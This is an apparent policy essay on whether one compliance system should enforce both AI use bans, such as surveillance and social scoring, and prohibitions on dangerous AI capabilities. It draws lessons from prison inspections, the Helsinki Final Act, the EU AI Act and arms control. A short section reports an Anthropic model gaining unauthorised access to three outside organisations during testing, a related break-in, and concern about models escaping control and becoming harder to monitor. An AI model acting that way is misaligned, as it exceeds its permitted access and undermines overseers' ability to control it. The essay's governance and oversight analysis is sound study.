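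These reports will probably catch mistakes more often than banned uses. The software's maker may want to fix a failure that leads to a wrongful arrest, but a social scoring system that ranks everyone as the city intended hasn't malfunctioned, and the city has no reason to report it. The maker may not know about a banned use either, because the Act lets police withhold sensitive operational information from it. With a dangerous model, however, unexpected behaviour can be the first evidence of its capabilities, so early reports are useful even when nobody is hurt.

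California's law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. One office could presumably receive both these reports and complaints about surveillance, as long as it passed each to people who could investigate it.

| Tool | Breaches of a use ban | Breaches of a capability prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and registers | Very little, except leads on a known suspect | Large undeclared groups of chips |
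| Checks on what chips are doing | The type of work, but rarely its purpose | Training that doesn't match the declaration |
| Complaints from victims | Open scoring and surveillance that people notice | Usually nothing until the system harms someone |
| Whistleblowers | Secret surveillance and its purpose | Secret runs, if enough people know and dare to talk |
| Incident reports | Errors more than deliberate abuse | Early signs of danger, if the law covers unreleased models |

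## What happened where one regime joined rights protection with inspection or security?

Governments have sometimes combined the protection of individual rights with inspections or military security, so there is some evidence on how well this works. International inspectors visit prisons to prevent torture. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 covered human rights and military security in one agreement. The EU's AI Act gives a single office powers over some banned uses and over the most advanced models.

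### Visits to places of detention

In the 1970s the Swiss banker Jean-Jacques Gautier proposed that governments agree in advance to let outsiders visit their prisons. The Red Cross already visited prisons, but it needed each government's permission. European states adopted the idea in a 1987 convention, which created the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture. The Committee has made more than 500 visits since 1990.

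The Optional Protocol to the UN torture convention extended the idea beyond Europe by creating the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a visiting body of 25 experts. The UN General Assembly adopted the Protocol in 2002 by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions. More than 90 states have joined it, but the United States, which voted against it, and China have not.

A government that joins either treaty accepts visits to any place where the authorities hold people, including police cells and psychiatric hospitals. Inspectors choose the places, move freely inside them, read the records and talk to detainees without guards present. The European committee usually announces a year ahead which countries it will visit, but it can arrive at a police station without warning. Governments can object only on limited grounds, such as national defence or serious disorder in a prison. Under the UN protocol,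 an objection can only postpone a visit.

The visits are routine, so no state has to accuse another before inspectors arrive. This avoids much of the political risk that seems to have kept states from ever requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In return for this access, the inspectors keep their findings confidential unless the government agrees to publish them. Most European governments now agree, and some have agreed in advance to the publication of every report. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the European committee can make a public statement by a two-thirds vote. It has made only about a dozen, the first in 1992 about Turkey. At the Ankara police headquarters, inspectors had found a bed with straps that matched detainees' descriptions of where officers gave them electric shocks.

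The UN subcommittee manages perhaps eight to ten visits in a good year, so a country might wait a decade for one. The Protocol therefore requires each party to set up its own independent visiting body, and about 80 have done so. These national bodies have similar rights of access and can return to a prison often enough to check whether anything has changed. Their weakness is that they depend on their own government for money and often for the appointment of their members.

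Neither international visiting body hears complaints. In the UN system, the Committee against Torture, a separate group of ten experts, hears them, and in Europe the European Court of Human Rights does. One reason for the separation is that prison staff may be more open with inspectors who aren't preparing a case against them. Inspectors can also ask for more than the legal minimum. In *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016), the Court considered the European committee's recommendation of at least four square metres per prisoner in a shared cell, but kept its own threshold of three, below which it strongly presumes a violation. It explained that the committee's job is prevention, while the Court decides individual cases.

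The separation isn't complete, because judges often rely on the committee's published reports. A prisoner who could never prove alone how crowded a whole prison was can cite the inspectors' measurements. The EU city resident whose face is on a police list could likewise cite an inspector's report on the police database.

### Do the visits reduce torture?

The best-known study, Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), compared 16 countries over 30 years. The safeguards with the strongest link to less torture were everyday detention practices, such as telling relatives about an arrest, letting the suspect see a lawyer promptly and holding people only in official places. Prosecuting torturers came next, followed by independent monitoring. Complaints procedures had no measurable effect.

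That last result is a little surprising, given how much human rights systems depend on complaints. Victims may have been too frightened to complain, or the complaints offices may have been weak, so the result doesn't show that a well-run office would be useless. The result for monitoring is uncertain too, because governments often admit inspectors while making other reforms, and the data ended in 2014, only eight years after the UN protocol took effect.

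In Turkey, for example, it is hard to say how much the European committee's visits would have achieved alone, because the country was also trying to join the EU, which wanted similar reforms. By the mid-2000s, Turkey had cut the time police could hold a suspect before a judge saw them to a maximum of four days, and the committee was hearing fewer allegations of severe abuse. The visits probably helped by showing which reforms to ask for.

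Inspectors can also miss places that nobody has told them about. Poland, Romania and Lithuania had accepted the European committee's visits when they let the CIA run secret prisons on their territory between 2002 and 2006. Journalists and human rights investigators uncovered the prisons, and the European Court later ruled against all three countries.

Inspectors sometimes can't get into a site even when they suspect it. In May 2016 the UN subcommittee suspended a visit to Ukraine because officials had denied it access to places where it suspected the security service was holding people. It completed the visit that September. In October 2022 two Australian state governments kept the inspectors out of some facilities, and the subcommittee cancelled the rest of its visit a few months later. Australia was a democracy that had signed up voluntarily, so secretive regimes weren't the only ones to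 deny access.

A similar body could usefully inspect AI surveillance. Its inspectors could visit a police control room without warning, look at the list of faces, ask to see a judge's approval for each one, and talk privately to the officers who run the searches. Carver and Handley's results suggest that the inspectors should spend much of their time checking routine safeguards, such as whether the police record every search and use only registered systems.

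Inspecting police use of face recognition would be harder than inspecting a prison in one respect, because the people on a list of faces wouldn't be there to interview. Inspectors would have to rely on records of past searches, so the law would have to require records that officers couldn't edit. A police force could also run the software on a rented server that inspectors didn't know about, much as the CIA kept its secret prisons hidden from inspectors.

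The torture-prevention model is less suitable for a capability ban, although routine visits and advance consent would help there too. A confidential report that only the accused government could read would not reassure a rival state. The European committee also corresponds with governments for months, while a secret training run might be over in three months.

### Security and human rights at Helsinki

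The Helsinki Final Act was a bargain between the two sides in the Cold War. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments wanted promises on human rights, family reunification and the movement of information. In August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States and Canada, signed the Act, which covered both and was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

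Neither part had inspections at first, and the military part got them much earlier:

| Year and place | Military security | Human rights |
|---|---|---|
| 1975, Helsinki | 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops; observers only if the host invites them | General promises, with review meetings every few years |
| 1986, Stockholm | 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops; inspections that the host can't refuse | No new procedure |
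| 1989, Vienna | A mandate for talks on cutting conventional forces | States can demand answers from each other about individual cases |
| 1991, Moscow | No new procedure | In serious cases, ten states acting together can send experts without the host's consent |

Under the Stockholm rules, a host state had to admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request, but it could keep them away from sensitive sites. Inspectors had 48 hours to finish their work. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev had offered for a nuclear test ban in the 1960s. The United States made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, twelve years after the Final Act.

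The signatories left the monitoring of the Final Act's human rights provisions to each other, and private citizens soon joined in. Soviet newspapers had printed the whole text, so people knew what their government had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of abuses and sent it to the signatory governments. It produced 195 documents in six years. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and the Charter 77 movement in Czechoslovakia used the Final Act in its appeals.

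The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in February 1977. A court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. By September 1982 the group had only three active members, and they closed it down. Citizens could supply information without any right of inspection, but the authorities punished them severely for it.

The groups would have had much less influence without Western governments to receive their reports. The US Congress set up a commission in 1976 to monitor compliance with the Final Act, and diplomats raised cases from the reports at the review meetings.

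### Did the link help?

Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that communist governments accepted the human rights promises in the Helsinki Accords to get recognition and better relations with the West. In his account, dissidents then used the promises to organise, and Western governments couldn't easily ignore them. In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), Sarah Snyder credits a network of activists and sympathetic officials with keeping human rights on the diplomatic agenda.

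In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin argues that organised opposition was tiny everywhere in the Soviet bloc except Poland, and that the regimes fell mainly because of their own economic and political failures. The book is more about the collapse of 1989 than about Helsinki, but if he is right, the groups that used the Final Act can't have mattered as much as Thomas thinks.

Emigration figures fit a mixed view. The Final Act promised to make it easier for families to reunite across borders, and Soviet Jews had been trying to leave for years. About 51,000 left in 1979, fewer than 1,000 in 1984, when relations with the West were bad, and about 71,000 in 1989. The promise stayed the same throughout, while Soviet policy changed with the leadership and with what the government wanted from the West.

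There is better evidence that linking human rights to security gave each side something to trade. At the review meeting in Madrid, the Soviet bloc wanted a conference on military security and Western governments wanted stronger language on human rights. The final document of 1983 included both, and the conference produced the Stockholm inspections. At the next meeting, in Vienna, the United States refused to agree to a closing document until there was progress on human rights. By January 1989 the Soviet Union had freed hundreds of political prisoners and stopped jamming foreign radio stations.

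The trade was slow, however. The Madrid meeting lasted almost three years, partly because of a dispute over martial law in Poland, and military talks had to wait. That delay may have been tolerable for rules on army exercises, but it would be much harder to accept for a limit on AI training if developers were a year or two from building the banned system.

The link between rights and security was also mostly political. Military officers counted tanks near Minsk, while Orlov's group separately monitored human rights. Governments could copy this for AI by negotiating chip inspections and surveillance limits together but assigning the checks to different people. A government that badly wanted one might then accept the other.

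Neither half of the regime could force an unwilling state to cooperate. In 2018, 16 states used the Moscow procedure to investigate abuses in Chechnya. Russia refused to cooperate, and the expert assigned to investigate wrote the report without visiting Chechnya. In February 2022, Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm rules to ask Russia to explain the troops on Ukraine's border, and Russia didn't answer within the deadline.

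### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The AI Act comes closer than Helsinki to a single compliance system. It bans certain uses and requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. But it doesn't ban models above a given level of capability. The Act can therefore show whether one office can both enforce use bans and oversee advanced models, but not whether that office could enforce a capability ban.

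The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Responsibility for the banned uses is divided among three kinds of authority, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. In simplified form, the division looks like this:

| Who offers or uses the AI system | Who enforces the bans |
|---|---|
| A developer whose product runs on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot | The AI Office |
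| A very large online platform or search engine with built-in AI | The AI Office |
| Most other companies, and cities that use AI | National authorities |
| Police forces, border agencies and courts | National authorities |
| EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, gave the AI Office a larger share of this work. Parliament approved them in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The adopted text makes the AI Office the only supervisor of a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest platforms, so it is responsible for an image generator inside a big social network, even though the new ban on fake nudes has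 little to do with catastrophic risk.

Some cases will still involve two authorities. Suppose the city that rations housing scores its residents with a chatbot. The AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer, but the national authority supervises the city, because the city only uses the product. If the national authority suspects the developer as well, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

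The cases that worry human rights lawyers most, such as police use of facial recognition, remain largely under the supervision of national authorities. Governments may have wanted to keep control of these sensitive areas, but this means a national agency may have to investigate its own country's police.

### What the AI Office can inspect

The amendments gave the AI Office strong powers over the systems it supervises. According to the European Union's text, officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national police must help. A company that refuses an inspection order can be penalized up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse.

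If national law requires a judge's permission for a search, the judge can check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't decide whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the AI Office's decision was legal. Officials can use what they find only to enforce the AI Act, so companies have some protection if the search turns up unrelated secrets.

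Unlike the torture inspectors, the AI Office hears complaints, carries out inspections and imposes fines itself. The Commission has opened an online tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. This should help information reach the right investigators quickly, but companies may be less candid with inspectors whose office can fine them.

The inspection powers cover AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the underlying models themselves. For models, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require access. Refusing a request for information is punishable, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports. The power to enter premises also applies only in the EU. Officials could therefore search an office in Dublin to check whether a chatbot breaks a use ban, but they couldn't enter a data centre in Texas to look for an undeclared training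 run.

For a large company, the 3% maximum is also less than half the 7% maximum for a banned use. If fines reflected the possible harm, a banned use would probably carry the lower maximum.

Much of the information about models still comes from the companies that develop them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Future Society and two other organisations wrote an open letter to EU leaders, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The organisations objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these claims itself, including how much compute a developer used and what its safety tests found.

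This needs specialists, and the AI Office has few of them. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. Before the new powers took effect, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two figures may count slightly different groups, but either way, a few dozen people have to understand every advanced model on the EU market. A panel of 60 independent experts can advise them. The amended Act says the AI Office must have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

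### The first investigations

The AI Office's first big test was the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission also called a special meeting of its expert panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

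The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are sensible, but the AI Office would have to run its own tests to verify the answers.

In October, Euronews called the matter an investigation, but the Commission had not opened a formal case by 6 December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

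By then the AI Office had held its powers for 126 days. That is quick for a regulator dealing with a new law and two large foreign companies, but slow for enforcing a capability ban, because a developer could have started and finished a 90-day training run in that time.

The Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and both took place during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. The exemption makes sense for a law about products, because a company can't harm customers with something it hasn't released, but a capability prohibition would have to cover research too.

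There is less to report about the banned uses. Member states were still comparing their experience of enforcing the bans at a meeting on 18 November, according to Uuk. The European Commission says effective enforcement depends partly on governments giving national authorities enough staff and money.

EU countries can share an enforcement office because they already share a legal system. Their courts apply EU law, their police help EU inspectors, and the Court of Justice can fine a government that ignores its judgments. Foreign companies mostly comply because they want to sell to the EU's population of about 450 million. The United States and China have no common court, and neither could threaten the other's military AI projects with the loss of customers. Even within Europe, the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

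## Would a shared system damage either task, and could separation prevent it?

Nobody has yet run one compliance system for both kinds of ban, so predictions of harm rest on comparisons with prisons, nuclear deals and wars. These comparisons range from good evidence to little better than guesses.

### Secrecy and silence

An organisation that inspects AI training has to keep secrets, because its staff may see model weights or military work. Enforcing a use ban requires more openness, because people whom a city has scored can't challenge the score in court without evidence. If one confidentiality rule covered both tasks, it would probably be the stricter one, since leaked weights could spread a dangerous system.

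Weapons inspectors and human rights bodies already handle states' reports differently. States generally keep their weapons declarations confidential, as Dunworth notes, while human rights committees receive public reports and let civil society groups dispute them.

The Red Cross's visit to Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, shows the harm secrecy can do. In October 2003 its delegates found detainees naked in dark, empty cells. They interrupted the visit and demanded an explanation but, as was their usual practice, complained only to the authorities. Guards went on abusing prisoners. The public saw photographs in April 2004, after a soldier had given them to army investigators. A public protest in October might have stopped the abuse sooner, though the Red Cross might never have been allowed in without its promise of confidentiality.

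Weapons treaties can also become more open. Dunworth mentions that the states negotiating the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines rejected publishing their declarations, but the parties later made them public. Numbers of landmines are much less sensitive than model weights, so publication would work better for a list of data centres than for what inspectors see inside them.

Governments may also keep quiet about abuses so that a country continues to admit inspectors. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained no human rights provisions. The EU kept its existing human rights sanctions on Iranian officials but added no names between 2013 and April 2021, even after security forces killed hundreds of protesters in November 2019. Reuters reported in 2021 that the EU had avoided angering Iran in the hope of saving the deal.

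However, the nuclear deal was already separate from the human rights system. Separate bodies can't stop a foreign ministry from trading one concern for the other, but they can make sure that somebody keeps speaking out, as the UN's special rapporteurs on Iran did by publishing critical reports throughout this period.

An organisation with two tasks of its own may be even more tempted to stay silent. In the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, UN staff were trying to get aid to trapped civilians and collecting figures on how many had died. They were reluctant to publish the figures. An internal UN review concluded in 2012 that staff had seen silence about violations as the way to get more access for aid.

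The head of a joint AI body could face the same choice, since a country might deny inspectors access to its data centres if the body published a report on its surveillance. A head who believed that a secret training run could kill everyone would nearly always choose to keep access rather than publish. This is the best-evidenced of the predicted harms to use bans, and it is a good reason to give the two tasks different heads.

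### Safety monitoring turned on citizens

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and token that recorded who had been near whom, to help officials trace coronavirus infections. A minister promised that officials would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, the government admitted that the police could demand the data and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime.

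Monitoring for AI safety could also be misused, though there doesn't yet seem to be a documented case. Chip counts are fairly harmless, because a serial number and an address reveal little about anyone's private life. The danger is greater if inspectors can read customers' messages to find out how the chips are being used, or if officials track where AI researchers work, as the MIRI draft proposes. A repressive government could use those employment records to stop a dissident engineer from leaving the country.

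A safety regulator could also pressure developers. *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, by American law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly in Just Security, discusses a related dispute. When Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the US government told federal agencies to stop using its technology and moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk". Separately, the government ordered Anthropic to keep its Mythos model from foreign users because the model would be too dangerous in the wrong hands.

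These were powers over purchasing and exports, so the dispute doesn't show that safety inspectors would behave this way. But an agency that approves training runs would have even more leverage, because it could delay the next approval until the developer agreed to help with surveillance. Martin and Kelly propose binding the government too, with published criteria and decisions that people can challenge. Separating the two tasks wouldn't help much here, since a government could misuse a capability inspectorate even if it had nothing to do with rights.

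### What a capability prohibition could lose

If negotiators write one reporting article for the whole treaty, and most of the treaty is about rights, that article will probably require a report every few years. Governments that dislike inspections can then say that the treaty already has a way to check compliance.

This harm is mostly conjecture. Weak monitoring of the human rights promises made at Helsinki didn't stop the military promises from gaining compulsory inspections. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by doing the same, and still keep its general reporting article.

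A broad treaty could also weaken capability rules by leaving them vague. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favour a framework convention with a wide scope, plus specific obligations and ways to carry them out on issues where states already converge. They call this imperfect but perhaps the most tractable option. Such a treaty could start quickly, but the United States and China haven't agreed on a limit for AI training, so the detailed rules might cover easier subjects and leave only a few general promises about superintelligence.

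The more serious danger is that states will refuse inspectors who might also report abuses. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, writes that no region of China has developed rights protections that genuinely limit the state's access to data. A Chinese official might accept a foreign inspector who counts chips but refuse one who could also publish how the chips were being used on people's messages.

Some governments have admitted weapons inspectors while refusing human rights investigators. Under the 2015 deal, Iran gave the IAEA regular access to its enrichment plants, but it never let the UN's special rapporteur into the country. In 2018 Russia admitted American nuclear inspectors under the New START treaty but refused to cooperate with the expert investigating abuses in Chechnya. Both cases suggest that the governments saw the two kinds of visitor very differently, but neither shows that they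 would have turned the weapons inspectors away if those inspectors had also reported abuses.

El Salvador is a counterexample. In 1991, during its civil war, the UN sent a mission to monitor human rights. Its staff could go anywhere without notice and take complaints from anyone. After the peace agreement of January 1992, the same mission also verified the ceasefire and the disarmament of the guerrillas, using a separate military division. It missed weapons that the guerrillas had hidden abroad, until one of the stores exploded in Nicaragua in 1993. Both sides accepted the combined mission because they wanted the war to end and needed an outsider to check the other side. A joint system is therefore possible when governments want the agreement badly enough. The United States and China might want one that badly after an AI disaster, but designing a treaty on that assumption would be risky.

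The harm from national security exclusions is the easiest of these to demonstrate, because the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act already contain such exclusions. If a treaty applied the same kind of exclusion to a capability ban, a government could train a banned system in a military data centre without breaking the treaty.

Exclusions damage use bans too. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression group, found that some American cities' bans on face recognition exempt criminal investigations. It warns that exemptions "can swallow any rule", and that permissive rules may even encourage police to use the technology. Just Security published Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey's essay *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* in December 2023.

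Weapons treaties usually cover military sites, because the weapons are there, and protect other secrets through managed access. But countries can reintroduce exclusions through national law. The US Congress's 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the Convention gives no such right. Negotiators of an AI treaty could keep any exclusion out of the capability rules, but they would also have to watch whether parliaments added one later.

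### The case for sharing

Martin and Kelly think governments are wrong to treat the danger from human-level or smarter AI as separate from all other AI risks, because doing so makes that danger look speculative and distant. They argue that the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan each regulate the risk they most fear and neglect the others. For catastrophic risks, Martin and Kelly want binding rules enforced by an independent body, and eventually a treaty.

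*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes constraints on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI that others can verify, report on and independently audit. An auditor who followed a model from its training to its customers could catch some breaches of both kinds of ban, for example if a developer sold its best model to a police force for mass surveillance. But a system that audited only frontier models would miss mass face searches, which don't need one.

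A joint treaty might also attract more supporters. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists engineered pandemics and systematic human rights violations among the risks an agreement should prevent. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The essay lists many possible reasons for concern, including electricity use, lost jobs and cyberattacks.

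The poll doesn't show that these people would support a single treaty covering both bans, or that they would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. A joint treaty would also face opponents of both bans. Police forces that want face recognition would have a reason to lobby against it alongside companies that want to train larger models.

The practical arguments for a shared system are stronger. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to outlaw chemical weapons at home, an arrangement Dunworth describes as a division of labour between national agencies and the international body. A single national AI authority could similarly collect chip declarations, receive complaints about surveillance and answer questions from abroad. Companies would deal with one office, and a small country wouldn't need to recruit two sets of AI experts.

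Experts are scarce even at the EU's AI Office. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty on dangerous capabilities in which AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold. These institutes could also lend a few engineers to a regulator investigating a scoring system, since the audits and the investigation both need people who can read logs and test software.

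Engineers still shouldn't decide what counts as a breach of a use ban. ARTICLE 19 warns campaigners not to rely only on the argument that face recognition makes mistakes, because more accurate software would still be a surveillance tool. A safety engineer might correctly report that a face-matching system has a low error rate, but that wouldn't show whether its use breaches the ban.

Dunworth argues more broadly that designers of weapons treaties should learn from other fields, because they have mostly copied earlier weapons treaties. This "lock-in" leaves tools from human rights and environmental law underexplored. One such tool is the shadow report. For AI, independent engineers could publish their own estimate of a country's chips alongside the official declaration.

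Courts are another neglected tool. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to take a dispute about its meaning to the International Court of Justice if both sides agree, but no dispute has ever gone there. The OPCW can also ask the Court for a legal opinion, but hadn't done so when Dunworth wrote in 2019. Judges could settle whether improving an old model counts as training a new one, which might otherwise become a dispute about cheating, but they couldn't find a secret training run.

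An independent capability inspectorate can use all these tools without also becoming responsible for surveillance. It can publish summaries, accept shadow reports and ask a court for advice. Dunworth's finding is therefore a good argument for borrowing the tools but only a weak one for merging the two systems.

### Inspectors find something else

Suppose a treaty bans some AI uses and some AI capabilities, and sets the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre has 20,000 H100s, and its declared jobs account for 97% of the chips' time over 90 days. The missing 3% is equivalent to 600 chips running for the full 90 days. At 40% of capacity, those chips could do about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the limit, so inspectors ask what the chips were doing.

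The government is reading the population's private messages with a small language model, which would take about 600 chips. It has therefore kept the capability rule but broken the surveillance ban. To prove that no training took place, an engineer opens the list of jobs, and an inspector notices that some files have the names of opposition parties.

The government can clear itself of one breach only by showing evidence of the other. What happens next depends on who the inspectors work for:

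| | A single body | One secretariat with two branches | Two independent bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors may record | Chip use and the file names | Chip use, plus a brief referral if the treaty allows one | Chip use only |
| Whom they may tell | Colleagues who investigate surveillance | Their own branch, and perhaps an official who handles referrals | Their own body and the states that receive its reports |
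| How the host probably reacts | Hides the job list or refuses entry next time | Cooperates warily and looks for leaks | Cooperates, if it trusts the inspectors to keep quiet |
| What the people under surveillance gain | A strong case, if inspectors get in | Perhaps a separate inquiry | Nothing directly |

If one body enforced both bans, the inspector could copy the file names and a colleague could open a surveillance case the next day. That would be best for the people whose messages the government read, but it would probably happen only once. The government would refuse to open the job list at the next inspection, and so would other governments with surveillance to hide.

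Those refusals would make it harder to find illegal training. In an invented example, 100 data centres have unexplained chip time. Ten are training banned systems, 30 are running banned surveillance and 60 have made bookkeeping errors. If inspectors ignore everything except training, the last two groups can safely explain themselves, and only the 10 sites training banned systems refuse. If inspectors also report surveillance, 40 sites refuse, and the chance that a refusal conceals training falls from 100% to 25%. Inspectors who still took a refusal as a sign of training would usually be wrong, and American leaders made this kind of mistake about Iraq.

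If one body has two branches, the treaty has to specify what information they can share. If they can share nothing, the host is in much the same position as with two bodies. A compromise would let the chip inspector send the surveillance branch one sentence suggesting that it look at a particular data centre. The branch would then have to gather its own evidence from contracts, complaints and insiders. But if a surveillance inquiry began a month after every awkward chip inspection, governments would soon work out why. They would also know that both branches had the same head, who could be pressed to share more, or to drop the surveillance inquiry to protect chip inspections.

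Two independent bodies could adopt a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which limits inspection reports to facts relevant to compliance with the treaty. The inspector would report that the 600 chips were running finished models and that there was no sign of training, but would leave out the file names. This is uncomfortable, because an official who knows that a government is spying on its opponents would have to keep quiet about it.

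The inspectors may not stay silent, either. The MIRI draft puts American and Chinese officials on site for some training runs, and they would probably tell their governments what they had seen, whatever the treaty said. Either government could then publish the information or use it as a threat. Separating the organisations would work better if the inspectors were international staff with no duty to report to their governments, though even they could leak information.

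Keeping the names from the inspectors would be better still. A sealed device that gave only a yes-or-no answer about training would avoid the dilemma, if engineers could build one that rival states trusted.

Separating investigators can also do harm. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, American rules restricted what intelligence officers could share with criminal investigators. In August 2001, FBI headquarters told an experienced criminal investigator that he couldn't join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission concluded that staff had misunderstood the rules, which would have allowed more cooperation. An AI treaty would need a short list of what inspectors can share, because officials who are unsure may share nothing. The treaty might include an exception for an immediate threat to life. Each further exception would help some victims but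 give governments another reason to refuse inspectors entry.

### What to share and what to separate

The data centre example suggests that separation matters most where one official would see the evidence of both breaches. Other parts of the system can be joint with much less risk:

| Part of the system | Share or separate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Share | Governments that want one ban can trade support for the other |
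| Training and test laboratories | Share | AI experts are scarce, and both tasks need people who understand logs and models |
| National contact office | Share, with separate files | One address is simpler for companies and the public, but complaints contain personal data |
| Office for complaints and whistleblowers | Share only the first step | People may not know which rule applies, so staff can sort reports and pass them on |
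| Declarations and periodic reports | Separate | The public needs to read about surveillance, while some details of chip sites must stay secret |
| Chip register | Separate | Surveillance investigators rarely need it, and can ask about a named suspect |
| Site inspections | Separate | Governments may refuse inspectors who can report unrelated abuses |
| Judging breaches | Separate | Courts weigh purposes and exceptions, while technical experts measure computing and abilities |
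| Penalties | Separate | Punishing a government for illegal training shouldn't take away its residents' right to complain |
| National security exclusions | Separate | An exclusion that persuades states to join a rights treaty could empty a capability prohibition |

Shared experts would need some limits. An engineer could work on surveillance cases one year and inspect data centres the next, but shouldn't do both in the same country. Otherwise that country's government could reasonably suspect the engineer of using what they learned on one job in the other.

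The national office is also safer to use for receiving information than for judging compliance. If its government spies on citizens, those citizens need somewhere else to complain. Rival states won't trust the office to report a secret training run either, so the international inspectors would have to check its declarations themselves.

Penalties need to be separate partly because international law treats the two kinds of ban differently. A state can sometimes respond to another's breach with *countermeasures*, temporarily breaking one of its own obligations. Dunworth notes that countermeasures can't affect obligations that protect fundamental human rights, and that their place in arms control is less clear. If one state broke a training limit, others might suspend some technical cooperation, but they couldn't lawfully respond by surveilling their own citizens.

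It is less clear whether the two bodies should share a budget. Separate budgets would keep each body from losing funds to the other, but governments have much more reason to pay for chip inspections than for surveillance inquiries. A joint budget could reserve a fixed percentage for the rights body, so that a government paying for inspections of its rivals would also have to fund scrutiny of itself. It is doubtful that powerful states would agree to this, given how little they now pay for the UN's human rights committees.

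Use investigators and capability inspectors don't have to share information equally with each other. If investigators looking into police surveillance found an undeclared group of 10,000 chips, they could tell the capability inspectors without revealing who had complained. The police might then be less willing to let investigators in, but human rights investigators already face many refusals, and a hidden group of that size could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.
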